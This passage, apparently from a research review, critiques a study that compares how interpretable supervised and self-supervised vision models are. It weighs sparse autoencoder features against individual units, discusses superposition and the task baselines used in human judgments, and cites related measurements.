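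The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. CLIP and SigLIP score low even though they learned from captions written by people, so a lack of human supervision can't be the whole explanation. Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to foundation-style pretraining in general, but foundation models usually also learn from different and much larger image collections. The test photographs, the images for the sparse autoencoders and the classification task that determined which features to test all came from ImageNet. If the supervised transformers learned from ImageNet labels, as is common, they may have had an advantage.

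Other measures assess different properties and rank supervised and self-supervised training differently. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) reports that self-supervised transformers separate visual attributes better than supervised ones, and Robinson and Bonner found that the units of self-supervised transformers were more specialized for predicting brain activity. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) compares how closely whole representations correspond to labelled concepts. Among self-supervised ResNet-50 networks, a newer version of MoCo did best, and self-supervised transformers scored higher than the ResNets.

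### The case against comparing units

Colin and colleagues chose features from sparse autoencoders because they consider units a poor basis for comparing models. If superposition makes most units respond to several concepts, a test of units measures how a model packs its features as well as how understandable they are. Suppose two models have equally understandable features, but the first has one feature per unit and the second has three. A test of units would rank the first model higher. Colin and colleagues report that in their 2024 study of convolutional networks, superposition affected the networks to different degrees, so tests of single neurons could hide differences between them.

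Colin and colleagues also object to the two-image task that Zimmermann and colleagues used to compare nine models, because people may choose correctly by ruling out the wrong image, without understanding the unit. To test this, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal little about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a version of ViT-B with larger patches. In the original study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. These scores are about 23 percentage points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and about 26 above it for the transformer, which reverses the models' order. Some of the similarity between the nine models may therefore come from the task.

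Besides the limits of Broden's vocabulary, Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection equates matching a label with being understandable.

These are good reasons not to rank models by their units alone, but sparse autoencoder features can't show whether training aligns concepts with units, because they don't depend on how the layer is rotated. ViT-B's high score would be the same if none of its features lay on a unit. Sparse autoencoders also add some uncertainty. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Keeping only the matched features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points.

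One small pilot compares units directly with sparse autoencoder features, and another allows a rough comparison. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used an automated evaluation to compare 100 random neurons with 100 random sparse autoencoder features and found the features substantially more interpretable. Before their main experiment, Colin and colleagues collected judgments on 80 DINOv2 neurons, which scored 0.56 on average. If this score uses the localizability scale, the neurons did little better than a click on an average pixel would, while DINOv2's sparse autoencoder features scored 0.71. However, the researchers selected those features for their importance to classification, which may have made them easier to recognize.

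Low scores for units would be unsurprising in the last layer of a vision transformer, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. Neither pilot compared the units with randomly rotated axes, so the units could still have scored higher than random directions.
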